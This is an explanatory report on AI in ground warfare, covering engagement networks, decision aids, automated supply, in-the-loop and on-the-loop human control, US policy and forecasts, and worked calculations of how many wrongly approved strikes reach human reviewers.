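# Battlefield AI in Ground Forces: Engagement Networks, Decision Aids, Automated Supply and Human Control

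## The three kinds of system and how an army decides

Battlefield AI is software that takes over part of the work of fighting on land, such as picking enemy vehicles out of drone video, matching them to guns, drafting plans and forecasting a unit's ammunition needs. It comes in three main forms. Engagement networks link sensors and weapons to quickly send a detected target's details to a gun or missile that can hit it. Decision aids sort information for officers and recommend what to do. Automated supply predicts what units will run short of and delivers it, partly with uncrewed vehicles.

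Armies are already buying some of these systems. On 1 October 2026 the acting US Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to speed up work on several autonomous systems so that it can field them by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. They cover target acquisition, resupply by watercraft and autonomous "fires", the military word for artillery, rockets and other weapons that strike from a distance, among other uses.

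Most of the dispute over such systems is about how much of a decision people still make once the software is running. Knowing how a ground force decides without the software makes this easier to judge.

### From mission to orders

A staff prepares the decisions that a commander makes. In a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, the staff includes officers for intelligence, operations, supply and fires, and much of what the commander knows about the battle comes through them. US Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process. Its seven steps appear in the U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* and have nearly the same names today.

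The process begins with receipt of mission, when an order arrives from the headquarters above. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, what the enemy and the ground are like, and what resources the unit has. The staff then develops several courses of action, or candidate plans. It war-games these plans, playing each through against the enemy's likely moves, and compares the results, often in a table that scores every plan against the same criteria (the "decision matrix" of the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a guide for staff officers). The commander approves a plan, and the staff turns it into orders for the units below.

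The commander's approval is a short step at the end of a long planning process. The Lightning Press's study guide to the process gives forty pages to mission analysis, plan development and war-gaming, and two pages to approval. Page counts are a crude measure, but they give a fair idea of where the work lies. Developers of planning software have aimed at the same middle steps. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that officers at the US Army's staff college have tried AI agents in mission analysis, and its *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes their use of language models in war-gaming.

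Decision software appeals to armies because it could save time. In the Army's 2015 handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, trainers describe units that had lost much of their ability to plan in detail and often skipped steps because they had so few hours. The problem remained eight years later, when Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced a new handbook meant to reverse poor planning in exercises. His remedy was more training. Software could do some of the analysis instead, but a staff that can't do the analysis itself will also have trouble checking the software's work.

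In the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), leaders keep revising the plan after the order goes out, as circumstances change. They may also use mission command, which means stating the aim and letting subordinates choose how to reach it. For example, a captain is told that the enemy must not cross the river before dark, and why, and decides for himself where to dig in. This suits war because the captain can often see things that headquarters can't.

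AI could make this arrangement more or less centralised, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats the balance between central and local decision as one of the things AI changes. A colonel who can watch every drone feed can start choosing the captain's targets for him, but the same connections could let the captain use the brigade's guns directly. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, favour software that condenses reports going up and guidance going down. In their view, mission command depends on different levels knowing different things, so not everyone needs to see everything.

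### One artillery strike, step by step

The plan settles what the brigade most wants to destroy. The attack on each target then follows a shorter sequence, the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A break at any step stops the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) covers this sequence under dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during a battle, and the U.S. Army's *FM 3-60* has an appendix named after the six steps.

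A brigade defending a river crossing, for example, might make enemy artillery its top-priority target. A drone crew finds two long vehicles under trees beside a farm. To fix them, the crew flies closer and reads off their coordinates, while an intelligence officer compares their shapes with known types and checks a radar report of gunfire from the same area. He judges that they are self-propelled howitzers, large guns on tracks. The drone stays overhead to track them because such guns tend to move soon after firing.

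At brigade headquarters, the fires officer must now choose a weapon, which is the target step. A rocket launcher has plenty of ammunition, but its rockets would spread across the farmyard, and there is a house 150 metres from the vehicles. A gun battery is in range and more precise, but low on shells. She checks that no friendly troops are nearby, chooses the battery and approves the strike under authority delegated by the commander. The battery fires, which is the engage step. The drone crew then assesses the damage and sees one vehicle burning and the other gone. The fires officer must decide whether to go after it.

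### Where each kind of system enters

An engagement network links sensors, software and weapons, and automates some or all of the work of getting a detected target's details to a suitable weapon. It can be used in every step of the farm strike. Software marks the vehicles in the video, calculates their coordinates, tracks them from one camera to the next, checks which guns have the range and the shells, sends firing data to the battery and compares images from before and after the strike. Much of the time saved comes from automating handovers, in which one soldier would otherwise radio a grid reference to another, who would type it into a different machine. Mistakes, including false positives (things the software wrongly marks as targets), travel through the network as fast as correct reports.

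A decision aid is software that sorts information or recommends a target, weapon or plan, and leaves the formal decision to a person. In the farm strike it would work mainly at the fix step, where it labels the vehicles, and at the target step, where it ranks them against other targets and proposes the battery to fire on them. It may also have been used days earlier, if planning software helped put artillery at the top of the brigade's list. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) write that commanders are especially interested in such tools at the operational level of war, where they have to combine a great deal of information quickly, and insist that armies also understand the tools' limits. A decision aid's role ends with its recommendation, but the same product can also be part of an engagement network, which goes on to send the target to a gun.

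Automated supply is software that predicts needs and directs supplies, together with the uncrewed vehicles that deliver them. "Self-deploying logistics" does this without waiting for a request. Automated supply affects the target step, even though it doesn't find or attack anything, because the fires officer could choose only among weapons that had ammunition. If software had detected the battery's ammunition use the day before and sent a robot truck with shells, she could have planned for a second salvo. If it had sent those shells to another brigade, her only option might have been the rocket launcher, and the house was within the area where its rockets could land.

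### In the loop, on the loop, fully autonomous

With a human in the loop, a system cannot attack until a person approves. In the farm strike, the fires officer has to press a button before the battery receives its orders. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Here the software assigns the battery and starts a countdown, which the officer can cancel. If the network is fully autonomous, someone switched it on that morning with instructions to attack howitzers across the river, and nobody looks at these two vehicles before the shells land.

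The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines these categories a little differently. In the policy, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator. Weapons that a supervisor can override also meet this definition, so a system with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates this category with having a human in the loop.

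The policy lets a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition. The operator must still select the targets. These can be a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank in general. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one under the original approval.

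The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on how an army uses it. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. But the operator makes the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. An army could change that practice without building a new drone.

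US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser condition than requiring a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the common belief that the policy requires a human in the loop a myth. A Defense Department official nevertheless told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, in June 2026, that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. The wording of the policy may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Many governments and campaigners prefer another standard, "meaningful human control", though they disagree about what it requires.

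### What the approving officer decides

In a version of the farm example with a decision aid and a human in the loop, the software has gone through video from eight drones overnight and marked sixty objects. It has set fifty aside as doubtful and ranked the other ten. The vehicles by the farm are first on the list, with the label "self-propelled howitzer", a confidence score, a recommended battery and a button to approve the strike. The fires officer has half a minute before the next item appears, and she approves it.

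The decision is formally hers, but the software had already determined her options, their order and their descriptions. She cannot tell from her screen if the vehicles are really a tractor and a slurry tanker, and she cannot pick a real howitzer if it is among the fifty discarded objects. The same thing can happen in planning, when a commander chooses freely among three courses of action that a program drafted and never sees a fourth.

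Human staffs also filter, rank and recommend options for commanders, and they get tired. But a commander can ask her intelligence officer how sure he is, and over months she learns which of her officers exaggerate. She can't test a confidence score this way unless the designers have built in a way to see what it is based on. Errors also spread differently, since every brigade that uses the same software may make the same mistake at the same time.

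So "in the loop" describes little more than where the approval comes in the process. Whether the approval controls the outcome depends on how long the officer has, what she can see besides the recommendation and what consequences she faces for refusing. A rough test is to give her a wrong recommendation and see whether the strike still goes ahead. If it usually does, the software is deciding, even if the procedure requires her approval. By this test, a supervisor on the loop with ten minutes and a live picture might have more control than an approver in the loop with ten seconds.

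Automation bias is one reason an approver might misjudge a machine's output. It means relying on the output more than its accuracy warrants. An officer displays this bias if the drone picture plainly shows a tractor and she approves because the label reads "howitzer". If the picture is too blurred to tell and the software is nearly always right, accepting its label may be sensible, even when it turns out wrong. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer ignores every label for a month after one bad one. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, worries about over-reliance in planning as well. He examines COA-GPT, an experimental program that generates courses of action, and cites the American "body count" in Vietnam as an earlier case of misplaced faith in numbers.

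### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs whom and what a force may attack and the care it must take. It applies to attacks with autonomous weapons just as it does to other attacks, as the Turkish outlet A News noted in a November 2026 report on treaty talks in Geneva. Three of its principles matter most here.

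Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. In the farm strike, this means determining whether the targets are howitzers or tractors. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Before the strike, the fires officer has to weigh the harm to people who may be in the house against the value of destroying two guns, using the information she has at the time. Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon and calling off the strike if a family walks into the yard.

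Software that recognises vehicles helps mainly with distinction. Proportionality requires comparing two unlike things, expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage, and the result can change from hour to hour at the same coordinates. Precautions take time, which an engagement network is meant to save.

### Kinds of evidence

Claims about these systems rest on different kinds of evidence. Forecasts and army plans record what officers and analysts expect. Calculations estimate what would happen if software had a given error rate and people had a given number of seconds to review its output, so their accuracy depends on those assumptions. Field trials can measure how fast a network works on a training range, where the enemy is absent or follows a script.

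Software tests compare the machine's products with human ones. In the staff-college trial of mission analysis, fourteen students working by hand competed with two students using AI agents. Such a trial can show how quickly a small team produces an analysis and how good it is, but not whether an exhausted brigade staff would catch the errors. To test that, researchers need to run experiments on people, planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the participants miss.

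Reports from wars describe real conditions, but the armies involved control much of what outsiders learn. Accident investigations reconstruct in detail why particular attacks went wrong, but they leave out the attacks that went right, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks go wrong. Lawyers and philosophers study what an attacker owes to the people an attack may harm and who should answer for a mistake, but they need facts from all the other kinds of evidence to apply their conclusions to a given system.

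## What armies predict and plan

Military forecasts of AI in ground combat go back more than a decade. Most predict that machines will act too fast for people to approve each action, so people will supervise them instead. Many of the forecasters work for the institutions that would buy or use the machines, which is a reason for caution.

### The battlefield of 2050, imagined in 2015

In March 2015 the University of Maryland held a two-day workshop for the US Army Research Laboratory on what ground combat would look like around 2050. *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts and colleagues, 2015) lists 29 participants. Ten came from civilian universities and ten from the Defense Department's agencies, schools and laboratories. The rest came from companies, research institutes, a defence news site and the World Future Society.

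The organisers asked participants to imagine falling asleep in 2015 and waking up in the middle of a battle in 2050. They compared this to someone who fell asleep in 1881 and woke in 1916 to machine guns, aircraft and long-range artillery, but still recognised at least half of what he saw. The participants then split into two groups, one for sensing and deciding and one for moving, fighting and supply. Each group picked the developments it thought most important and explained why they were "somewhat likely" and how an enemy might counter them. The organisers kept budgets, policy and current programmes out of the discussion, although these often decide whether an army buys a machine.

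The group on decision-making expected software to make many of the decisions that people made in 2015. Programs would filter, check and combine reports, choose who should see them and direct sensors, all according to their own interpretation of the commander's intent. The group expected this mainly because people would fall behind the flow of information. That explains why an army would want such software, but it doesn't show that engineers can make it reliable.

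The participants also expected soldiers, robots and programs to form teams by themselves and reorganize them during a fight. They cited apps that share data with one another and a video of small quadcopters performing the James Bond theme as early signs of this. These examples show that machines can coordinate when nobody interferes. In a war the enemy would interfere, and the participants listed jamming, hacking and planted "moles" among the likely countermeasures.

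Kott and colleagues thought the pace would often force people to be on the loop instead of in it. Being on the loop usually means that a supervisor can stop the machine, but they describe a weaker role, in which people watch what the machines do and can act only afterwards or in anticipation. In the farm strike, the fires officer could change the software's instructions before the next target came up, but it was too late to save the farm.

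The organisers made a different forecast for weapons in a short companion article, *War of 2050*, which says that any system able to apply force will remain under human control (Kott, Alberts and Wang, 2015). They assume that the armies of 2050 will obey a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which a group of scientists had recently called for. Governments were still holding treaty talks in Geneva in November 2026, so this part of the forecast depends on diplomacy that hasn't yet succeeded.

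The workshop's ideas also included force fields and invisibility cloaks, which suggests that an idea needed little evidence to be included. One of its more sober conclusions was that commanders in 2050 would still lack perfect information, because deception would improve along with sensors.

### Putting numbers on it

Later forecasters did state probabilities. Three teams of US Army War College students, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, answered questions set by senior Army officials. The teams expressed likelihood with phrases from a standard list, in which "likely" means 56–70% and "highly likely" means 71–85%. Because the choice of phrase determines the percentages, they mostly reflect how confident a team felt.

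Adams, Shuford and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*, think it highly likely that worries about ethics and bias will keep humans in the loop through 2030. They also think it highly likely that by 2040 many important systems, including those for command and intelligence, will have moved well towards a human on the loop. They expect software agents to replace or assist many of a commander's staff officers, and artillery systems to rank and attack targets autonomously. They name supply as one of the most likely areas for quick gains.

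In *Techno Warfare 2035*, Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues (2023), from the same class, expect people to give up more control, and sooner. They foresee a shift by 2035 from a human in the loop to a human out of the loop, at least in some attacks and defences. They argue that once one army removes people from the process, its rivals may have to do the same. This could be true even if the machines made more mistakes than people, provided that speed still won battles.

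In *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*, Frazier, Jordan and colleagues (2024) judge it highly likely that closer integration of people and machines will fundamentally reshape warfare by 2040, with some of the largest effects on command and manoeuvre. They are more cautious about intelligence, fires and supply, because technology companies would rather build for larger civilian markets. They also list work that should stay with people. In their view, commanders will almost certainly remain responsible for their soldiers' morale and welfare, and AI is highly unlikely to replace human reasoning about strategy in a crisis.

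These studies deserve less weight than their percentages suggest. Adams and colleagues state that they were not subject experts, had little time and held only moderate confidence in their overall estimate. Some of their evidence comes from executives at companies with an interest in the answer. An Intel executive gave a date for the arrival of 6G networks, and a Nokia executive described what 6G will do for armies. Many of the predictions are also too vague to check, such as whether AI will have "fundamentally reshaped" war by 2040. Whether people are still in the loop in 2030 should be fairly easy to check.

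Carlson and colleagues started from "intelligentized" warfare, a Chinese term for war in which AI, data networks and uncrewed systems are central. China's defence white paper of July 2019 described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Elsa Kania, an American analyst who reads Chinese military writing, reported in 2017 that some Chinese military thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", after which human thought could no longer keep up with combat. The Maryland workshop had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier.

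The agreement between the American and Chinese militaries is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read each other's work. American planners cite Chinese ambitions as a reason to automate, and Chinese writers study American programmes. Chinese military essays are also poor evidence of what a Chinese brigade can do today.

### Official positions on human judgment

In August 2026 the US Marine Corps released Ground Combat Element 2040, a plan for its ground forces over the next fifteen years. New technology "never replaces human judgment" in this plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps bets on techy, but human-centric ground warfare*. The plan still includes AI-enabled command networks and robots for the most dangerous tasks, and in some cases robots would fully replace manoeuvre units.

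Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, who heads plans and operations for the Marine Corps, told reporters that people should remain central because an enemy will at some point in a war disable the robots and the fast decision software. The outcome will then depend on what the Marines can do without them. He acknowledged that an enemy who let machines choose targets without human involvement would gain "at least a momentary advantage". His case therefore depends on the machines failing before that advantage becomes decisive.

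James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argued the opposite in a paper published the same week. He expects autonomous systems to fight the early, decisive engagements by themselves, and any military that insists on a human in or on the loop to lose. His disagreement with Bargeron depends on how long the machines keep working under attack. If jamming stops them within hours, trained people will decide the battle, but if the machines last for weeks, it may be over before people can affect the outcome. Forecasting cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how particular machines hold up against a capable enemy.

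Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, doubts that the Marines' statement is a prediction. He told DefenseScoop that it reflects today's view, and that the Corps would "set off alarm bells" if it forecast autonomous weapons without human oversight. If he is right, the plan shows what a service can say publicly in 2026 more reliably than what it will do in 2040.

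By contrast, a less public document describes a smaller role for humans. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how US forces decide what to strike. Only the 2018 version is public, but Bloomberg News reviewed the new one and described it in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of future war, together with enemies' progress in AI, may even require "completely autonomous systems".

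The same doctrine tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. But it also predicts that AI will process intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity, so the person overseeing it would have to catch errors in work she couldn't redo herself. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but contains none. The Pentagon has a separate policy on autonomous weapons, which the president's June memorandum gave it 90 days to update.

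A Pentagon official gave Bloomberg the same "always in the loop" assurance that NOTUS reported, and added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the new chapter, which is about what may come next. The official was describing current practice, so the assurance can't serve as a promise about later systems.

### Plans with deadlines

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the US military. Hegseth named the one-year effort to set it up Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger, heavily armoured French army.

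The command remains mostly a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo from the project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser. They want to nominate a first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operational capability, when a new unit can begin basic work, by 1 October. Congress could slow them down. According to National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. West and Strasiser write that if Congress doesn't pass it, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

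The Army's guidance of 1 October is more concrete. It sets out the equipment the Army wants by fiscal 2028 and orders a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, a single purchasing office for autonomy and more drone and robotics specialists. Two weeks later the Army assigned experiments to its corps, each a force of several divisions. According to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026), I Corps will test an autonomous artillery battery and a company of autonomous supply boats, III Corps will test an armoured reconnaissance company, and V Corps will test a company that clears obstacles.

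The evidence for the plan is limited. In a simulation by the Army Research Laboratory, 13 soldiers spent two weeks running a mixed force that included a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and an aircraft, against an enemy controlled by other people. The soldiers adapted quickly and reported a stable workload as their missions grew more complex. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) notes that the study didn't show an operational brigade manoeuvring autonomously. The study makes the idea more plausible for a small team in a simulator, which doesn't reproduce physical problems such as vehicles getting stuck in mud.

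West and Strasiser promised in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They gave no start date for operational tests. Fielding is due by fiscal 2028, so the Army may have little time to learn from a bad result before it has organised units around the equipment.

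### What happened to earlier planning machines

Armies have long promised software that helps commanders think ahead, and two American projects show how those promises turned out. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, came out of Army-funded research around 2000. Alexander Kott, who later led the 2050 workshop report, was one of its developers. An officer gave the program the outline of a plan, such as which battalion would attack along which route. CADET then filled in the tasks, timings, expected losses and likely enemy reactions, and arranged them in the kind of schedule a brigade staff draws up by hand.

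CADET worked fairly well in small trials. Experienced officers graded its plans about the same as plans written by human staffs, and it took minutes where the staffs took hours. But it did not become a standard tool for brigades, probably in part because its developers had written its tactical knowledge by hand, and somebody would have had to revise it whenever weapons or tactics changed. Staffs also get to know a plan by making it, well enough to change it when the battle goes wrong, and a grade for the finished plan does not measure that.

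The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, started the more ambitious Deep Green in 2008. A commander would sketch an option on a screen while describing it aloud, and software would turn the sketch into a plan. A simulator called Blitzkrieg would play friendly options against enemy ones to generate many possible futures. A third part, Crystal Ball, would follow the real battle, estimate which futures were becoming more likely and warn the commander when he needed a new plan.

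Researchers built working parts of Deep Green, and the sketching software appears to have advanced furthest, but the complete system never became a normal part of brigade planning. One difficulty was the number of possible sequences of decisions. If each side has five options at each of four decision points, there are 25 combinations at each point and 25⁴, or 390,625, possible sequences. The software has to discard most of them, and its choice depends on how well it models the enemy. Crystal Ball also needed an accurate live picture of the battle, which an enemy tries to disrupt.

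Other forecasts have run into similar trouble. One presenter at the 2015 workshop said that information fusion, the automatic combining of reports from many sensors, had fallen short of the hype of 2005–2010 because people had expected human-like understanding from systems that performed well below human level. Frazier and colleagues recall Land Warrior, a wearable computer system for infantry that the Army cancelled after spending over half a billion dollars on it. The Army later revived the idea, which they see as a reason to expect similar equipment by 2040.

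Today's software need not fail in the same way. Language models such as the one behind COA-GPT can take a plan in ordinary English and draft the details without hand-written tactical rules, which removes one of CADET's main limits. They still need reliable information about the battle and a sound idea of what the enemy might do. The older projects are a useful warning that a system can do well in a demonstration without being practical for tired staffs to use every day.

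Official forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. The two commands whose leaders put the questions to the War College have since merged, and Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* reports that a branch of the merged organisation is becoming the Army's new autonomy command. If it fields an autonomous battery by 2028, the forecasters will have correctly predicted what the Army would buy, but that will not show that the battery can tell a howitzer from a farm vehicle.

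The next big official forecast will come from Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future war. It is due to report on 28 January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its leaders are Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes the Altius drone. Luckey knows a great deal about what such weapons can do, but his company also stands to gain if the Pentagon decides it needs more of them.

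## Speed, error rates and human review: the arguments in numbers

Most forecasts of automated war rest on the argument that the side that decides faster hits first, so an army that requires a person to approve each attack is at a disadvantage. *Underground op at Charing Cross*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, predicts that the force quickest to decide and to send in its aircraft and artillery "will be the one that survives". *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) quotes a stronger warning that a force without fully autonomous systems may be unable to compete with an enemy that has them.

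Much of the thinking about speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes the loop faster can act while its enemy is still working out what happened. But this justifies removing human approval only if the time saved affects who wins, the approval is what takes the time, and the machine is accurate enough that its mistakes don't cancel the gain.

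### Where seconds matter

The argument works best for defence against rockets, missiles and drones. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, describes Israel's Iron Dome, which tracks incoming missiles and automatically launches interceptors at those heading for populated areas. It reportedly takes 15 seconds from launch to impact and stops 90% of the missiles fired at the areas it covers. An officer who took a minute to decide would usually be too late. Mistakes are also rarer and less serious than in ground attack, since few civilian objects fly towards a town on a rocket's path. A mistaken launch normally wastes an interceptor worth $40,000 to $60,000, but the result is much worse if the object is a friendly aircraft.

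Kuntz notes that enough missiles arriving fast enough will saturate any defence system, even one that fires automatically. In one exchange, Israel's defence cost ten times as much as the Hezbollah attack it largely stopped.

Speed matters much less in planned attacks. If a brigade wants to destroy a bridge tomorrow morning, the bridge will not move during a two-hour review, and the staff can use that time to find out who lives next to it.

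The howitzers by the farm fall in between. Suppose they will drive off eight minutes after the drone finds them. If soldiers take six minutes to pass grid references by radio and the shells take one to arrive, the fires officer has one minute to decide. If a network passes the references in one minute, she has six. So automation can give the approving officer more time, provided her commander doesn't use the time saved to attack sooner. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) make a similar point about Boyd's loop in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*. They expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting, which directly helps the person who still has to decide.

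Kuntz thinks a large invasion might also move too fast for people to review each strike. She imagines Warsaw Pact tanks setting off for West Germany from barracks 100 miles away, with few NATO troops in their path. A network would have to identify each tank, assign it a weapon and fire, and she thinks it might have to run autonomously to do this in time. A rough calculation makes the need for autonomy less certain. At 25 miles an hour, the tanks would take four hours to reach the border. If there were 2,000 tanks and each took a minute to review, forty reviewers could finish in fifty minutes. Deciding whether an invasion has really begun is harder, and dividing the work among forty people wouldn't make that decision faster.

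The war in Ukraine gives some reason to doubt that faster decisions lead to faster wars. Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, argues that AI has helped to slow battle down, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his 2025 book. His example is the battle of Bakhmut, which lasted from July 2022 to May 2023. Surveillance made movement so dangerous that even small units could advance only after a long duel to destroy the enemy's sensors. King's argument is about the pace of a whole campaign, though, and a gun crew could still lose one of those duels by firing a minute late.

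Neads and colleagues cite the Australian ethicist Jai Galliott, who denies that an arms race in semi-autonomous robots is inevitable and thinks that talk of a "capability gap" serves to justify hurried adoption. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that enemies adapt. A drone swarm might easily defeat a modern infantry company, but the company would probably have changed its methods by the time such swarms were common.

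### When both sides automate

If both armies automate, each system may start reacting to the other. Suppose a network on one side of a tense border misidentifies a burning truck as a rocket launch and shells the position. The other side's radar traces the shells back to the guns, and its network fires at them. The first network now detects a real attack and fires again. If each exchange takes two minutes and a general needs twenty minutes to find out what is happening, ten exchanges will have taken place before she can order a halt.

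Vestner (2021) warns in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* that the battlefield "singularity" forecast by some Chinese military thinkers could cause accidents and unintended escalation. Lindsay traces this fear to the 1980s debate over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for automated defence against ballistic missiles, when one analyst warned of "destruction-entrusted automatic devices", or DEAD. More recently, the retired British general Jonathon Riley wrote in issue 27 of CHACR's *Ares & Athena*, a British Army research journal, that letting AI replace people in command would logically end in war between AI-led forces.

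Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, are less convinced. They point out that most such scenarios assume traditional combat, with AI-enabled weapons aimed at enemy formations. A clever enemy would avoid that kind of fight, corrupt the machines' data or try to split an alliance, and the war would drag on. Their argument is more persuasive for a long war than for the first hour of a border crisis, when neither army has had time to adapt. A mistaken exchange could also do the most damage in that hour, because it could start the war.

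Commanders could reduce the danger by limiting how many times a system may fire before a person renews its authority, but this would sacrifice some speed. There is still little evidence about how likely such a spiral is, though Vestner cites a tabletop exercise that suggests one way it might begin. In that exercise, AI in nuclear command systems proved vulnerable to malicious manipulation.

### The labour of reviewing targets

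Another argument for delegation is that a network would find too many targets for people to check. The calculations below are illustrations, not measurements. At 1,500 targets a day, a figure from field trials of engagement networks, a new target arrives every 58 seconds, far too fast for one careful officer. But at ten minutes each, the reviews take 250 person-hours a day, which is about 21 people working 12-hour shifts. An army with the sensors and ammunition to attack that many targets can also provide 21 reviewers.

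The total labour is therefore manageable, but delay may be an obstacle. With twenty-one people on two shifts, ten or eleven are working at any moment, which is just enough for an average hour. If an enemy attack produces 300 targets in one hour, ten reviewers will need five hours to review them, and any howitzers near the end of the queue will have left. The headquarters could keep spare reviewers for such hours, or cut each review to two minutes. It could also review the most urgent targets first, but it would probably need software to rank them.

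Qualified reviewers may also be scarce. They need to recognise vehicles from above, know where friendly troops are and understand the law well enough to refuse a strike. Training them takes years, and a headquarters full of them is an attractive target. They could work from another country, but they would depend on communications that the enemy can jam.

### How many approved attacks are wrong

Suppose a network examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets and 9,900 are things like tractors, vans and burnt-out wrecks. If the software classifies 98% of each group correctly, it flags 98 of the targets but also 198 of the other objects, and human reviewers would have to catch those 198 mistakes. Only about a third of its 296 flags are correct, because there are 99 times as many other objects as targets.

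A reviewer who approves 95% of the real targets that reach her approves about 93. If she catches 90% of the false positives, 20 get through, and about 18% of the attacks she approves are wrong. If she catches half, 99 get through, and about 52% are wrong. These percentages are much lower if 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are lawful targets, as might happen when the drones are watching an enemy assembly area.

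| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | False positives caught | Correct attacks approved | Wrong attacks approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 93 | 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 50% | 93 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 931 | 18 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 931 | 90 | 9% |

The same software can therefore do well over an enemy column and badly over farmland. A "wrong" attack here means any attack on something that isn't a lawful target, such as an empty wreck or a family's car.

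To get the share of wrong attacks down to 5% in the farmland case, the reviewer would have to catch about 97.5% of the false positives. If she still caught only half, the software would have to correctly classify 99.9% of the harmless objects.

These figures also show how many more wrong attacks a shorter review might allow. If a network sends reviewers 1,500 flags a day and a third are correct, about 1,000 are false positives. If cutting each review from ten minutes to two lowered the share of false positives that reviewers catch from 90% to 50%, they would approve about 500 wrong attacks a day instead of 100.

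A reviewer who sees only the machine's data will probably catch fewer errors, because the false positives on her screen are the objects that the software rated most similar to howitzers. Whatever caused the software's error, such as a long pipe seen from above at dusk, may mislead her too. Suppose 120 of the 198 false positives are obvious errors, such as shadows, and she catches 114 of them. The other 78 look like guns in the picture, and she catches 16. She approves the remaining 68, so about 42% of the attacks she approves are wrong.

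If she can also check a radar record of recent gunfire, she might catch 62 of the 78 lookalikes. That would leave 22 false positives and reduce the share of wrong attacks to 19%. A second reviewer looking at the same picture would help less, because he would probably misidentify the same vehicles.

These calculations don't show how a real network performs. That requires measuring how common lawful targets are in the area the network covers, how often the software is wrong about each kind of object, and how many of its errors reviewers catch. Kuntz found no sign that the Pentagon has department-wide measures of its software's accuracy, though some individual programmes have excellent ones. Even good figures from a test range could mislead if most of the objects there were tanks. Finding out whether officers would make fewer mistakes without the software requires testing them on the same objects.

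### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

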